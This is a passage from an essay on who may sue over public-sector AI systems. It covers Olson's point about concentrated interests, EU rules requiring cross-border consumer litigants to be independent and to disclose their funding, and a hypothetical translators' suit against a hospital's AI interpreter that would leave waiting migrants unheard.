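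The right to sue without a personal injury also tends to favour people who can pay a lawyer. Olson's argument about small groups with a lot at stake applies to lawsuits as much as to meetings. A rival software supplier could pay a campaign group to sue over Avola and hope to win the next contract. The EU directive guards against some of this by requiring a consumer organisation that sues in another member country to be an independent non-profit, to have been publicly active for at least a year, and to disclose how it is funded.

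Disclosure doesn't help when an honest group speaks for only some of the people affected. Suppose a translators' association sues to stop a Portuguese hospital from using an AI interpreter. Its members know well how a mistranslated dose can hurt a patient, but they also stand to lose work. Migrants who now wait three weeks for a human interpreter might accept more errors to see a doctor today. The court will hear from the translators and the hospital, but not from the migrants unless somebody goes to the waiting room and asks them.
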